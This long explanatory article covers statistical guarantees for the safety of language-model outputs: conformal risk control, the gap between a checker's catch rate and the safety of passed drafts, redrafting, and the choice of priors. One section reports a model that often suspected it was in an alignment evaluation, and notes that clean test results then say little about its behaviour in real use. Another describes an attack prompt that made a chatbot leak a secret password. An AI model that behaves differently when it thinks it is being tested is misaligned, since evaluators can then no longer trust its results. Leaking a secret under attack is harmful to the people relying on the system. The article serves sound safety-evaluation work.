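With ten examples, the stricter rule's average risk in the simulation was 0.176, less than half of what the target allowed, so in practice it would reject many acceptable outputs. With 1,000 photographs, it increased the average list only from 2.93 to 3.04 objects. An older method, also designed to give a high-probability guarantee, never exceeded the target risk, but its lists averaged 3.57 objects. Snell and Griffiths ran that method with Hoeffding's inequality, which is often loose, so a sharper bound might have narrowed the gap.

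### The prompts

A large calibration set makes the threshold more dependable on average over prompts, but it doesn't guarantee anything for a particular prompt. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) cites a known result that, without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee a stated coverage for each prompt from finite data.

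The data provide almost no information about a rare prompt. For example, a rule might use 3,000 labelled tests to decide whether the assistant may answer a prompt that makes up one in a million requests. The prompt will be absent from the tests 99.7% of the time. When it is absent, the test results are the same whether reviewers would label every answer to it safe or every answer unsafe, provided the labels for all other prompts are unchanged.

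Now suppose the rule must keep the chance of an unsafe answer to this prompt at or below 10% in both worlds. In the unsafe world, the rule can let the assistant answer at most 10% of the time. The tests nearly always look the same in the safe world, so the rule can let the assistant answer at most 10.3% of the time there. The same argument applies to every other rare prompt, and most long prompts are rare, so a rule with this guarantee would refuse nearly everything.

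Developers can avoid this result by assuming that similar prompts carry similar risks, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. If they have enough calibration data, they can also settle for a separate guarantee for each of a few groups of prompts, though each guarantee still averages over the prompts in its group.

Ye and colleagues' system samples several answers to a question, scores them with a separate model and keeps those that pass a threshold, which varies with the question's estimated difficulty. Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one kept answer is correct. The coverage guarantee holds for averages that weight questions by a chosen set of features, such as difficulty, but not for each question.

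On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they aimed for 95% coverage and sorted the problems into five groups by difficulty. A single threshold covered 95.1% of problems overall but only 79.9% in the group with the lowest coverage. The variable threshold raised that group's coverage to 88.5% and cut the average number of kept answers from 4.7 to 2.4. The remaining shortfall may be partly due to chance, since the lowest of five noisy estimates tends to underestimate the true coverage.

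A learned threshold without the conformal correction also reached 88.5% on GSM8K, so the improvement there came from adapting to difficulty. On simulated data with a 90% target, the correction did raise coverage in the worst group, from 84.3% to 88.7%. On the TriviaQA benchmark with an 80% target, the version that shortened its lists of answers covered only 76.2% of questions overall, while a version without this shortening covered 80.1%.

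*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to long answers. Its system splits an answer into factual claims and deletes those for which the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on a numerical summary of the prompt's meaning, so the system doesn't need a topic label. An answer counts as covered if every remaining claim is correct.

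They tested eight topics with an 80% target. For Google's Gemma-3 model, a single threshold covered 65% of answers about artworks and 88% of answers about films. The adaptive threshold brought these to 81% and 80%, and the average deviation from the target across topics fell from 6.45 to 0.85 percentage points. However, results for individual topics varied more between data splits, and the formal guarantee is still only an average over all prompts.

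Both methods deleted about four in five of the correct claims. An answer whose remaining claims are all correct may therefore be too short to be useful, so a report on such a system should state how much it deletes.

### The accepted answers

An assistant that can abstain has two different error rates. Suppose users send 1,000 requests, and the assistant answers 100 and declines the rest. If 20 of its answers are unsafe, then 2% of requests have received an unsafe answer, but 20% of the answers are unsafe. The second figure is the *error among accepted outputs*:

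expected number of accepted errors / expected number of accepted outputs

A guarantee that at most 5% of requests receive an unsafe answer would hold here, even though one in five answers that users see is unsafe. The chance that the checker passes an unsafe draft is a third quantity, calculated over unsafe drafts only.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, develop methods for both kinds of error. They recommend limiting the total risk when an organisation can tolerate only a fixed amount of harm, and the average risk per accepted output when it wants to use only low-risk outputs. For AI-written radiology reports that clinicians will read, they suggest limiting the average risk per accepted report. A limit on the total would allow a system to release a few very unreliable reports as long as it withheld most of the others.

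It is harder to guarantee a low error rate among accepted outputs, because the threshold changes both the number of errors and the number of outputs. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, proposed a simple rule for setting the threshold. It sorts the calibration answers from least to most uncertain and, for a 20% target, accepts as many as possible while satisfying

(errors accepted) − 0.2 × (answers accepted) ≤ −1

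For example, it can accept ten answers with one error, or 25 with four. *LEC* proves that the error among accepted outputs, averaged over calibration sets and new cases, is then no higher than the target.

In November 2026, Wang, Ye and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier paper, published a counterexample in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. It used 25 calibration answers and four levels of uncertainty. They calculated the error among accepted outputs exactly, by going through all possible outcomes, and found that it was 20.8%, above the 20% target.

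The rule fails because the left side of the inequality can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. Each additional correct answer lowers it by 0.2, and each additional error raises it by 0.8. The rule searches for the most lenient threshold that satisfies the inequality, and sometimes finds one that does so only by luck.

The excess of 0.8 percentage points is small. In tests of four models on three question-answering benchmarks, the old rule's error never exceeded 20.3% at a 20% target. But one exact counterexample disproves the theorem, so a developer can't cite it as a guarantee.

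The replacement first uses separate data to certify a cautious threshold, then uses the final calibration data to extend it by a limited number of answers. On the CommonsenseQA benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters answered 77.5% of questions under the new method, with 7.8% errors. Under the old rule it answered almost every question, with 16% errors. Both error rates were below the 20% target, so the model gave up more than a fifth of its answers to gain the proof. Learn-then-test calibration may be the better choice, because it accepted more answers than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons and gives a high-probability guarantee for the threshold it selects.

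Wang and colleagues warn that their certificate doesn't provide "confidence conditional on passing". Suppose 1,000 teams apply for a certificate with a 95% confidence level, and 900 of them have systems that don't deserve one. If 5% of those 900 pass by luck, 45 teams will have an invalid certificate. If 60 of the 100 good systems also pass, 43% of all certificates are invalid, although only 4.5% of the teams that applied received an invalid one. The 95% applies to all attempts, including the failed ones, but a customer usually sees only the certificates.

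### Changes between testing and use

An ordinary change in customers can break the assumption that real requests resemble the tested ones. In the earlier example, medical questions made up 10% of requests and caused all the unsafe answers, and 0.1% of all answers were unsafe. If hospitals start using the assistant and half of all requests become medical, that rate rises to 0.5%, even though the assistant answers each kind of question as safely as before.

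*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example in which a similar change alters a conformal interval. A model's typical error in predicting a quantity doubles as x, a feature of the case, rises from 0 to 1. If all values of x are equally common in the calibration data, the 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus about 2.5. If low values are more common, as in the paper's second population, it is plus or minus about 2.1. The same case therefore gets a different interval in each population, even though the relationship between x and the outcome is identical.

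If a developer can estimate how much more or less common each kind of request has become, it can weight the calibration examples to match. Bai and Jin extend their method to such changes. Errors in the estimate lead to errors in the weights, and weighting can't account for a kind of request that was absent from the calibration data.

Attackers pose a harder problem because they look for the prompts that fail. Suppose one in 2,000 requests always produces an unsafe answer. The assistant would still have a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. An attacker who finds one of those requests can get an unsafe answer every time they send it. The average over ordinary users doesn't limit this attacker's success rate, so a developer needs separate evidence about attacks.

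Tested cases are also not exchangeable with real ones if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Clean results then limit only how often the model is unsafe when it suspects a test, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal what it does otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

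The 96% doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better. A model that was equally suspicious of real users might behave the same way with them. But an evaluator who can't rule out a difference has much less evidence than if all the tests counted. If the same share applied to the running example, the model would have shown suspicion in all but 120 of the 3,000 tests. A clean record in 120 tests supports a 95% upper bound of 2.5% instead of 0.1%. Even that bound assumes that those 120 tests are typical of real use and that the model had no unexpressed suspicions.

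### Whether coverage can be read as a posterior

If the calibration and test conditions match those of real use, one might read 90% coverage as a 90% posterior probability. Snell and Griffiths offer some support for this reading by deriving conformal prediction and conformal risk control as special cases of a Bayesian method. They present the method as a way to get Bayesian results without choosing a prior.

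Datta and colleagues argue that the two approaches differ fundamentally. A conformal method produces a set, such as an interval, but doesn't determine how probability is spread within it. Getting probabilities requires a further rule. The statistician Bruce Hill studied a natural one from the 1960s onwards. Because a new observation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 1) of falling into each of the n + 1 gaps between and beyond the n earlier observations.

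These equal chances are correct before anyone sees the data, but they can be unreasonable afterwards. After a single score, Hill's rule gives the next score a 50% chance of being higher, whatever the first score was. If the first draft scored 0.98 on a scale that ends at 1, most people would expect the next draft to score lower.

Datta and colleagues use earlier work by the statisticians Lane and Sudderth to prove that no ordinary probability model for exchangeable data can give these equal chances at every sample size. A weaker theory of probability allows them, but it leads to contradictions. For instance, an event can have a lower probability overall than it has in every possible case. A person who bets according to such probabilities can end up with a combination of bets that is certain to lose.

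This argument applies when people convert conformal sets into probabilities and then keep updating them. It doesn't affect the coverage guarantee, which Datta and colleagues accept as valid. They recommend using conformal methods as a final check, and a full probability model for anything that people will later update with new information or move to a new setting.

The Bayesian reconstruction similarly relies on keeping the same distribution of random weights after the losses are known. Snell and Griffiths state that their bounds hold for any prior consistent with the calibration data, but those priors can't include every reasonable prior. Suppose 2,000 earlier tests found an assistant unsafe half the time, and ten new tests of the same assistant find nothing unsafe. From the ten tests alone, the method gives a 95% probability that the unsafe rate is at most 26%. Anyone who knew about the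 earlier tests would still put the rate close to 50%.

The bound allows for every way of filling in the losses between the observed ones, but it leaves out earlier evidence about the rate itself. Its 95% is a reasonable degree of belief only for someone who has little such evidence. The bound also can't include facts about a particular answer, such as the log of eleven rejected drafts. To use that log, an engineer needs a prior probability that the answer is unsafe, and estimates of what fraction of safe answers and what fraction of unsafe answers follow eleven rejections.

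## Computing the probability that one returned output is unsafe

### Bayes' rule for a passed draft

Bayes' rule combines a prior with a checker's error rates to give the probability that a draft is unsafe once the checker has passed it. It needs three numbers for the kind of prompt in question:

- p, the share of drafts that are unsafe
- b, the share of unsafe drafts that the checker passes
- a, the share of safe drafts that the checker passes

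A draft is unsafe and passes with probability pb. It is safe and passes with probability (1 − p)a. Every passed draft is one or the other, so

P(unsafe | passed) = pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

where the bar means "given that".

Suppose the checker in the running example passes 1% of unsafe drafts and 95% of safe ones. On ordinary prompts, 0.1% of drafts are unsafe. Of 100,000 such drafts, 100 are unsafe, and the checker passes one of them. It also passes 94,905 of the 99,900 safe drafts. So about one in 95,000 passed drafts on ordinary prompts is unsafe, or about 0.001%.

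On a hard prompt, such as a well-disguised request for something dangerous, 99% of drafts are unsafe. Of 100,000 drafts, the checker passes 990 of the 99,000 unsafe ones and 950 of the 1,000 safe ones. A passed draft on a hard prompt therefore has a 51% chance of being unsafe.

The checker catches 99% of unsafe drafts in both cases, but the user wants to know what share of the passed drafts are safe. With these pass rates, that share would be 99% only if about 49% of all drafts were unsafe before the check.

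The rule is simpler in odds. When the checker passes a draft, the odds that the draft is unsafe are divided by a/b, which is 95 here. On a hard prompt, odds of 99 to 1 become 99 to 95, or roughly even. A checker is useful on such prompts only if the fraction of unsafe drafts it passes is much smaller than the fraction of the model's drafts that are safe, and here both are 1%.

### Redrafting until a draft passes

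Now suppose one prompt in 1,000 is hard, and the assistant redrafts until a draft passes. If the drafts for a prompt are independent, redrafting doesn't change the probability that a passed draft for that prompt is unsafe. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a similar result for systems that generate many candidate answers and submit one that a checker accepts. More candidates make it more likely that at least one passes, but for a given task they don't raise the share of accepted answers that are correct.

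Every prompt now gets an answer, so the unsafe rate over all returned outputs is

0.999 × 0.00105% + 0.001 × 51.03% = 0.052%

This is about 0.52 unsafe outputs per 1,000, and hard prompts account for 98% of them.

If the assistant instead drafts once and gives no answer after a rejection, only about 1 in 48,000 returned outputs is unsafe. This rate is 25 times lower than with redrafting, even though the model and checker are the same. The checker rejects 98% of drafts on hard prompts, so an assistant that drafts once rarely answers them. An assistant that redrafts continues until a draft passes, which takes about 52 drafts on average for a hard prompt, and the draft it returns has about a 50% chance of being unsafe.

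The checker also rejects 5% of safe drafts, so abstaining after one rejection would leave about 52,000 in every million requests unanswered. Nearly all of those requests would be ordinary.

The redrafting assistant described here could have completed the developer's 3,000 tests without an unsafe answer. On average, 3,000 requests would include three hard prompts and produce 1.6 unsafe answers, but the chance of no unsafe answers is (1 − 0.00052)^3000, or about 21%. The guarantee from those tests, that the procedure gives unsafe answers at most 0.1% of the time, would be correct because the true rate is 0.052%, yet a hard prompt would still get an unsafe answer about half the time.

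### Each rejection is evidence

Nobody labels incoming prompts as hard or ordinary, but we can use the log of rejected drafts to estimate which kind a prompt is. The checker rejects 98.06% of drafts on hard prompts and 5.09% on ordinary ones, so each rejection multiplies the odds that the prompt is hard by about 19. The final pass divides those odds by about 49, because drafts on ordinary prompts pass much more often.

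The odds that the prompt is hard start at 1 to 999. After four rejections and a pass, they are about 2.8 to 1, a probability of 74%. Since 51% of passed drafts on hard prompts are unsafe, the output is unsafe with probability 38%. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Rejections before the pass | Share of requests | Probability that the returned output is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8% | 0.002% |
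| 1 | 4.8% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.014% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 0.0024% | 38% |
| 5 or more | 0.091% | 51% |

The engineer who found eleven rejected drafts in the log should assign the answer a 51% probability of being unsafe, while a user who knows only that the assistant returned it should assign a probability of 0.052%.

The table also suggests a better design, in which the assistant gives up after three rejected drafts. This reduces the number of unsafe outputs per million requests from 521 to 40. About 1,075 requests get no answer, and 943 of those are hard prompts. This design is nearly as safe as abstaining after one rejection, which returns 20 unsafe outputs per million, and it turns away far fewer ordinary users.

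Real systems show the same pattern. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models rewrite short programs until they passed a benchmark's basic tests, then ran many more tests on the programs that passed. The share of passing programs that were wrong grew as they allowed more attempts. Most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model. The model passed the easy ones within a few attempts, so the later passes came mainly from hard tasks, where wrong programs are more common.

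Stroebl and colleagues also calculated that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if attempts take no compute. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

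An operator may also have evidence about a prompt before the first draft. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many mathematics, coding and proof problems. Each failure lowers the estimated chance that a problem is solvable, but without other information, all problems with the same number of failures get the same estimate. When Bae added a related model's past results on the same problems, the share solved in the hardest set rose from 14% to 27%. Most of that gain disappeared if the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers. An operator could similarly use an older model's rejection log to identify hard prompts, provided that the same prompts recur.

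### When the checker repeats its mistakes

These figures assume that drafts for the same prompt are independent, that the checker judges each one independently, and that its pass rates are the same on hard and ordinary prompts. If the checker's mistakes are correlated, the figures can change a great deal.

Suppose the developer adds a second check and requires a draft to pass both. If the two checks err independently, an unsafe draft passes both with probability 0.01% and a safe one with probability 90.25%. On a hard prompt, a draft that passes both then has a 1.1% probability of being unsafe. If the second check always gives the same result as the first, that probability stays at 51%. If the second check passes half of the unsafe drafts that the first one missed, the probability is 35%.

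The checker's mistakes can also depend on the prompt. Suppose it passes every unsafe draft on one hard prompt in 100, perhaps because of a trick in the wording, and none on the other 99. On average it still passes 1% of unsafe drafts on hard prompts. With redrafting, only about 1% of the answers to hard prompts are unsafe. But nobody can spot them from the log, because the checker passes an unsafe draft on a trick prompt straight away. An answer that follows four rejections is now almost certainly safe, whereas before it had a 38% chance of being unsafe.

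Correlation can also raise the probability that a returned output is unsafe. If the checker passes 2% of unsafe drafts on hard prompts and none on ordinary ones, its average pass rate for unsafe first drafts is still about 1%, but a draft it passes on a hard prompt is unsafe 68% of the time. The engineer therefore needs pass rates measured on hard prompts, with several drafts per prompt.

Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On average, a judge passed 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of right ones. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently, each passing wrong answers at the average rate of 50.7%, about 15% would have.

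Taking a majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the pass rate for wrong answers to 53.4% and for right answers to 95.5%. A majority pass divided the odds of a wrong answer by 1.79, compared with 1.84 for a pass from a single call, so it was slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right. Voting did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it cut the pass rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for right answers by 7%.

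Using a different model as the second checker doesn't necessarily make the two checkers' errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models that are accurate or that share a developer or base architecture. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of one leaderboard in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

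Some evidence, however, suggests that different models make mostly different mistakes as checkers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of three leading models and reported an average overlap of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These percentages are hard to interpret without the models' error rates. If overlap means the number of mistakes both checkers make divided by the number that at least one makes, independent checkers that each err 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%, and ones that each err 28% of the time by about 16%.

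### A voting system with real counts

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol tested a design they call repeated checking with regeneration, which is much like the running example. A model drafts a response, and several copies of a checker vote on it. If too few approve, the model writes new drafts until one gets enough votes.

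In one experiment, researchers gave a customer service chatbot an employee password to keep secret. They used a single attack prompt, which had made GPT-3.5 Turbo reveal the password in 11 of 50 trial drafts. They then ran the system with six checkers until it returned 1,000 responses. The system wrote 1,137 drafts and rejected 137, only one of them wrongly. Of the 1,000 returned responses, 32 were unsafe.

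These counts give all the terms of Bayes' rule. Of the 1,137 drafts, 168 were unsafe, so p is 14.8%. The system passed 32 of the unsafe drafts, so b is 19.0%, and 968 of the 969 safe drafts, so a is 99.9%. The rule then gives a 3.2% probability that a passed draft is unsafe, which matches the 32 unsafe responses in 1,000. The panel caught 81% of unsafe drafts, and 96.8% of the responses it passed were safe. Treating the catch rate as the probability that a passed draft is safe would therefore understate that probability here, whereas it would overstate it on the hard prompts above.

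Watts and Sokol had predicted the failure rate in two ways from the 50 trial drafts. One estimate assumed that every unsafe draft was equally likely to win a checker's vote, and gave 2.2%. The other used each draft's own approval rate and gave 4.2%. The observed 3.2% has a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 4.5%, which excludes the lower prediction. Some unsafe drafts fool most of the checkers, and those are the ones that get through. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but the 2.2% matches its formula with three. With four, the formula gives 0.35%.)

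The 3.2% is the failure rate over repeated runs on that one attack prompt. It is also the probability that a returned output is unsafe, for someone who knows only that the system returned a response to that prompt. If the drafts are independent, learning how many were rejected doesn't change this probability, because the kind of prompt is already known. A different attack could have a very different failure rate.

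The researchers also prove that the failure rate falls exponentially as the operator spends more on checkers. Their more cautious estimate for the password task is a failure rate of one in a trillion at about 160 times the cost of an unchecked response. The proof assumes that the response most likely to win approval is safe, which they acknowledge nobody can fully guarantee. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a leak that every checker approves. A sample of 50 drafts would contain no such draft 95% of the time, but adding checkers could not bring the failure rate below about 1 in 800.

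### C-SafeGen and redrafting within an answer

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks an answer while the model is writing it. A checker, also called a guardrail model, examines each completed claim. If it flags a claim, the system returns to the start of that claim and rewrites it.

The paper's first theorem gives an upper bound on risk that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The proof uses inequalities about averages, so it supports a bound on the average risk over prompts and outputs. The theorem's wording makes the result look like a probability for a single output because it refers to the risk of the output for a prompt x.

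"Risk" here is one minus the guardrail's score for how likely the answer is to be safe. A disguised unsafe answer with a 99% safety score therefore counts as a 1% risk, however many calibration examples there are. In experiments with harmful requests and automatically optimised attacks, the average risk stayed below the 10% target in every certified configuration, but that average was also calculated from guardrail scores. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the guardrail's quality and that new kinds of query or attack could undermine it.

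Rewriting claim by claim does not in general produce the same mix of answers as rewriting whole answers until one passes, although another theorem in the paper states that it does. Suppose the guardrail accepts two equally common openings to an answer, and 0.1% of continuations are unsafe after the first and 99% after the second. As in the running example, the guardrail passes 1% of unsafe continuations and 95% of safe ones.

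If the system rewrites whole answers, it usually abandons the bad opening, and about 1% of returned answers are unsafe. If it rewrites only the continuation, it keeps the bad opening and retries until a continuation passes, and about 26% of returned answers are unsafe. The bad opening has the same effect as a hard prompt. This doesn't affect the bound on average risk, which comes from testing the procedure as it actually runs.

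Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) apply the condition to the whole response in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*. They sample from what they call an "LLM posterior", the model's possible responses restricted to those with a high enough score. It describes which responses the system will return, not how likely a given response is to be correct. Their guarantee limits the expected loss, averaged over calibration data, prompts and responses.

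The method also treats abstaining as a possible draft that has a small fixed probability and always passes. If that probability were 1% in the running example, the assistant would abstain on about 34% of hard prompts but only 1% of ordinary ones, because so few other drafts pass on hard prompts.

### An estimate from test counts alone

An evaluator who doesn't know p, a or b can still estimate an output probability from the 3,000 clean tests. Let r be the share of returned outputs that are unsafe. Suppose that, before the tests, the evaluator considers every value of r from 0 to 1 equally plausible. This is a *uniform prior*. The chance of n clean tests at a given r is (1 − r)^n, so after the tests the plausibility of each r is proportional to that. Scaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives

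posterior density of r = (n + 1)(1 − r)^n

The average of r under this posterior is 1/(n + 2). After 3,000 clean tests, the probability that the next returned output is unsafe is therefore 1/3,002, or 0.033%. If x of the n tests had failed, the probability would be (x + 1)/(n + 2). This formula is the *rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century to work out the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

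The same posterior gives the probability that the next m outputs are all safe:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 clean tests, there is a 50% chance that the next 3,000 outputs will all be safe, and a 0.3% chance that the next million will be. Engineers have long known this limit for safety-critical software. *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) cites the result that a system which has run for x hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another x hours without one.

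The 1/3,002 probability applies to a new request from the same mix as the tests, when the evaluator knows nothing else about it. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues give formulas for adjusting the estimate when the mix changes. If the evaluator learns that the checker rejected four drafts before accepting this one, the probability that the output is unsafe rises to 38% under the assumptions above.

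Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that r exceeds t is (1 − t)^(n + 1). Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on r of 1 − 0.05^(1/3001), or 0.09977%. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for the same tests is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or 0.09981%.

The two bounds are so close because their formulas are nearly the same. When no test fails, the Clopper-Pearson method finds the rate t at which (1 − t)^n equals 5%. The Bayesian method finds the t at which the posterior probability of a rate above t equals 5%, and with a uniform prior that probability is (1 − t)^(n + 1). In general, the Bayesian upper bound with a uniform prior equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for the same number of failures and one extra safe test. One extra test hardly matters after 3,000 tests, but after ten clean tests the Bayesian bound is 23.8% and the Clopper-Pearson bound is 25.9%.

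The two bounds still mean different things, because only the Bayesian 95% is a probability about this assistant's rate. The Bayesian bound also depends on the prior, and with a different prior the two bounds differ numerically. The uniform prior gives a 50% probability to the assistant being unsafe more than half the time, so it is less neutral than it may look. Another standard "noninformative" prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight near 0 and 1. With 3,000 clean tests, it gives a probability of 1/6,002 that the next output is unsafe and an upper bound of 0.064%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the choice of prior matters much more in small samples. After 20 clean trials, "noninformative" priors give upper bounds from almost zero to 13.3%.

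They also explain why the 95% bound is usually the wrong number to put into Bayes' rule. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. Using the 95% upper bound for the test's false-positive rate gave Casey about a 2% chance of having it. But the probability of a false positive for one baby is the posterior average of that rate, which was 1/14,000 with a prior informed by medical experts. Using that average gave Casey about a 5% chance, so the "conservative" bound had made the disorder look less likely.

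The choice between an upper bound and an average also matters for the checker. Suppose the 1% pass rate for unsafe drafts came from a test in which the checker caught all 300 unsafe drafts. The 95% upper bound on the pass rate is then about 1%, but the posterior average with a uniform prior is 1/302, or 0.33%. If the first draft on a hard prompt passes, the probability that it is unsafe is 26% using the average and 51% using the bound.

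## Choosing a prior and defending it

### How much the answer depends on the prior

After four rejected drafts, the probability that the returned output is unsafe depends heavily on the share of prompts that are hard, which nobody has measured. The probability is 38% if one prompt in 1,000 is hard, 11% if one in 10,000 is, and 1.4% if one in 100,000 is. The table compares these three priors for other numbers of rejections.

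| Rejections before the pass | 1 in 1,000 hard | 1 in 10,000 hard | 1 in 100,000 hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 38% | 11% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 51% | 51% | 47% |
| 11 | 51% | 51% | 51% |

An output that passes the first time is very probably safe under all three priors, and after eleven rejections the evidence outweighs any of them. The choice of prior matters most between these cases, where an operator is most likely to be unsure what to do.

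The 3,000 clean tests do little to settle what share of prompts is hard. The chance of a clean run is 21% if one prompt in 1,000 is hard, 83% if one in 10,000 is, and 95% if one in 100,000 is. An evaluator who found these three shares equally plausible before the tests should now assign a 15% probability that the output after four rejections is unsafe. But a colleague who started with different weights would get a different figure from the same tests.

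### Taking the prior from records

A prior is easiest to defend when it comes from data, and the assistant's own log is a good source. About 91% of hard prompts lead to five or more rejections, compared with about one in three million ordinary prompts. If a log of a million requests contains 91 with at least five rejections, about 100 of the prompts were hard, or 1 in 10,000. This estimate needs no safety labels, but it relies on the checker's pass rates. If one prompt in 1,000 were hard, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of the 3,000 test requests had five or more rejections, so a test log with none would be evidence against that prior.

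A new assistant has no log, so its developer has to find other evidence for a prior. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists the past performance of similar systems, formal analysis of the code and better development methods as sources. Suppose an earlier assistant received 40 hard prompts in 400,000 requests. The model and the users have changed since then, so an engineer might give the old record a tenth of its weight and count it as 4 hard prompts in 40,000 requests.

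If the new assistant then receives 12 hard prompts in its first 20,000 requests, the combined estimate is 16 in 60,000, or 1 in 3,750. An output after four rejections is unsafe with probability 22%. That probability would be 13% if the old record had full weight and 32% if it were left out. The weight of one tenth is a judgement, so a risk report should state it and show the probabilities that other weights give.

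Incident reports are a weaker source because they leave out harm that nobody noticed or reported. If users report only one unsafe answer in 50, then four reports per million requests suggest about 200 unsafe answers per million. A developer who used the reported rate without correcting it would set a prior 50 times too low.

### The worst prior that fits

Sometimes the evidence supports a few beliefs about a system but not a whole prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from software reliability, uses only the beliefs that assessors can defend. Among the priors that fit those beliefs, it finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

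*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) traces the problem to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's protection software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators accepted a revised figure of 1 in 1,000. Some of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone fairly confident of the stricter figure could treat the weaker one as certain.

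To see when this is justified, suppose an assessor has a *credence* (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 1 − x that a system's failure rate is at most y. The assessor has no other beliefs about the rate. The worst prior puts the whole 1 − x on a rate of exactly y, and the remaining x on a rate of 1, meaning a system that always fails. The probability that the next output fails is the average of the two rates:

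(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

A 95% credence that at most 1 in 1,000 outputs is unsafe gives x = 0.05 and y = 0.001. The probability that one output is unsafe could then be as high as 5.1%. Nearly all of this comes from the 5% doubt, so lowering y would barely reduce it. To show that one output has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the assessor would need 99.91% credence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

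The 95% in this formula must be a credence. The 3,000 clean tests support a rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, but that confidence level describes the method, so it can't go into the formula. Suppose two evaluators agree that the assistant's unsafe rate is either 0.2% or 0.01%. Before testing, one has 50% credence in the higher rate and the other has 99%. After the 3,000 clean tests, both can report with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, but the first has 99.7% credence in that claim and the second has 75%.

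Discarding most of a prior also raises the probability an assessor has to report. With a uniform prior, the clean tests give about 95% credence that the rate of unsafe outputs is at most 0.1%, and the probability that the next output is unsafe is 0.033%. An assessor who kept only the 95% and the 0.1% would have to report 5.1%, about 150 times as much.

The bound improves quickly if the assessor states the credence before the clean tests, because a system that always fails can't pass even one test. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor has 95% credence that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is 5.05% before testing, 0.088% after 50 clean tests and 0.052% after 1,000. It never falls below 0.05%, the assessor's original y.

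In the running example, an assessor who had 95% credence in the 0.1% rate before the 3,000 tests could report a worst case of just over 0.1% after them. But that credence would have to rest on evidence other than the tests, or the assessor would be counting them twice.

The assessor can get below y by also giving some prior probability to the software never failing. If that probability is 50%, the 0.052% after 1,000 tests becomes 0.019%. Such a prior might be reasonable for a short program with a formal proof of correctness, but it is hard to defend for a language model, because random sampling usually leaves some chance of unsafe text.

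The worst prior also depends on the question. Suppose an assessor with the 95% credence and no test results wants the probability that the next 1,000 outputs are all safe. Treating 5.1% as the failure rate of every output would give a probability of practically zero, but the worst case is 35%. The 5% doubt is about the assistant as a whole, so the failures it allows for would occur together rather than independently in each output.

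Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to any number of future demands and to tests that include failures. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests give a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. With the worst prior that has those three probabilities, reaching the same 99% takes 46,861 clean tests.

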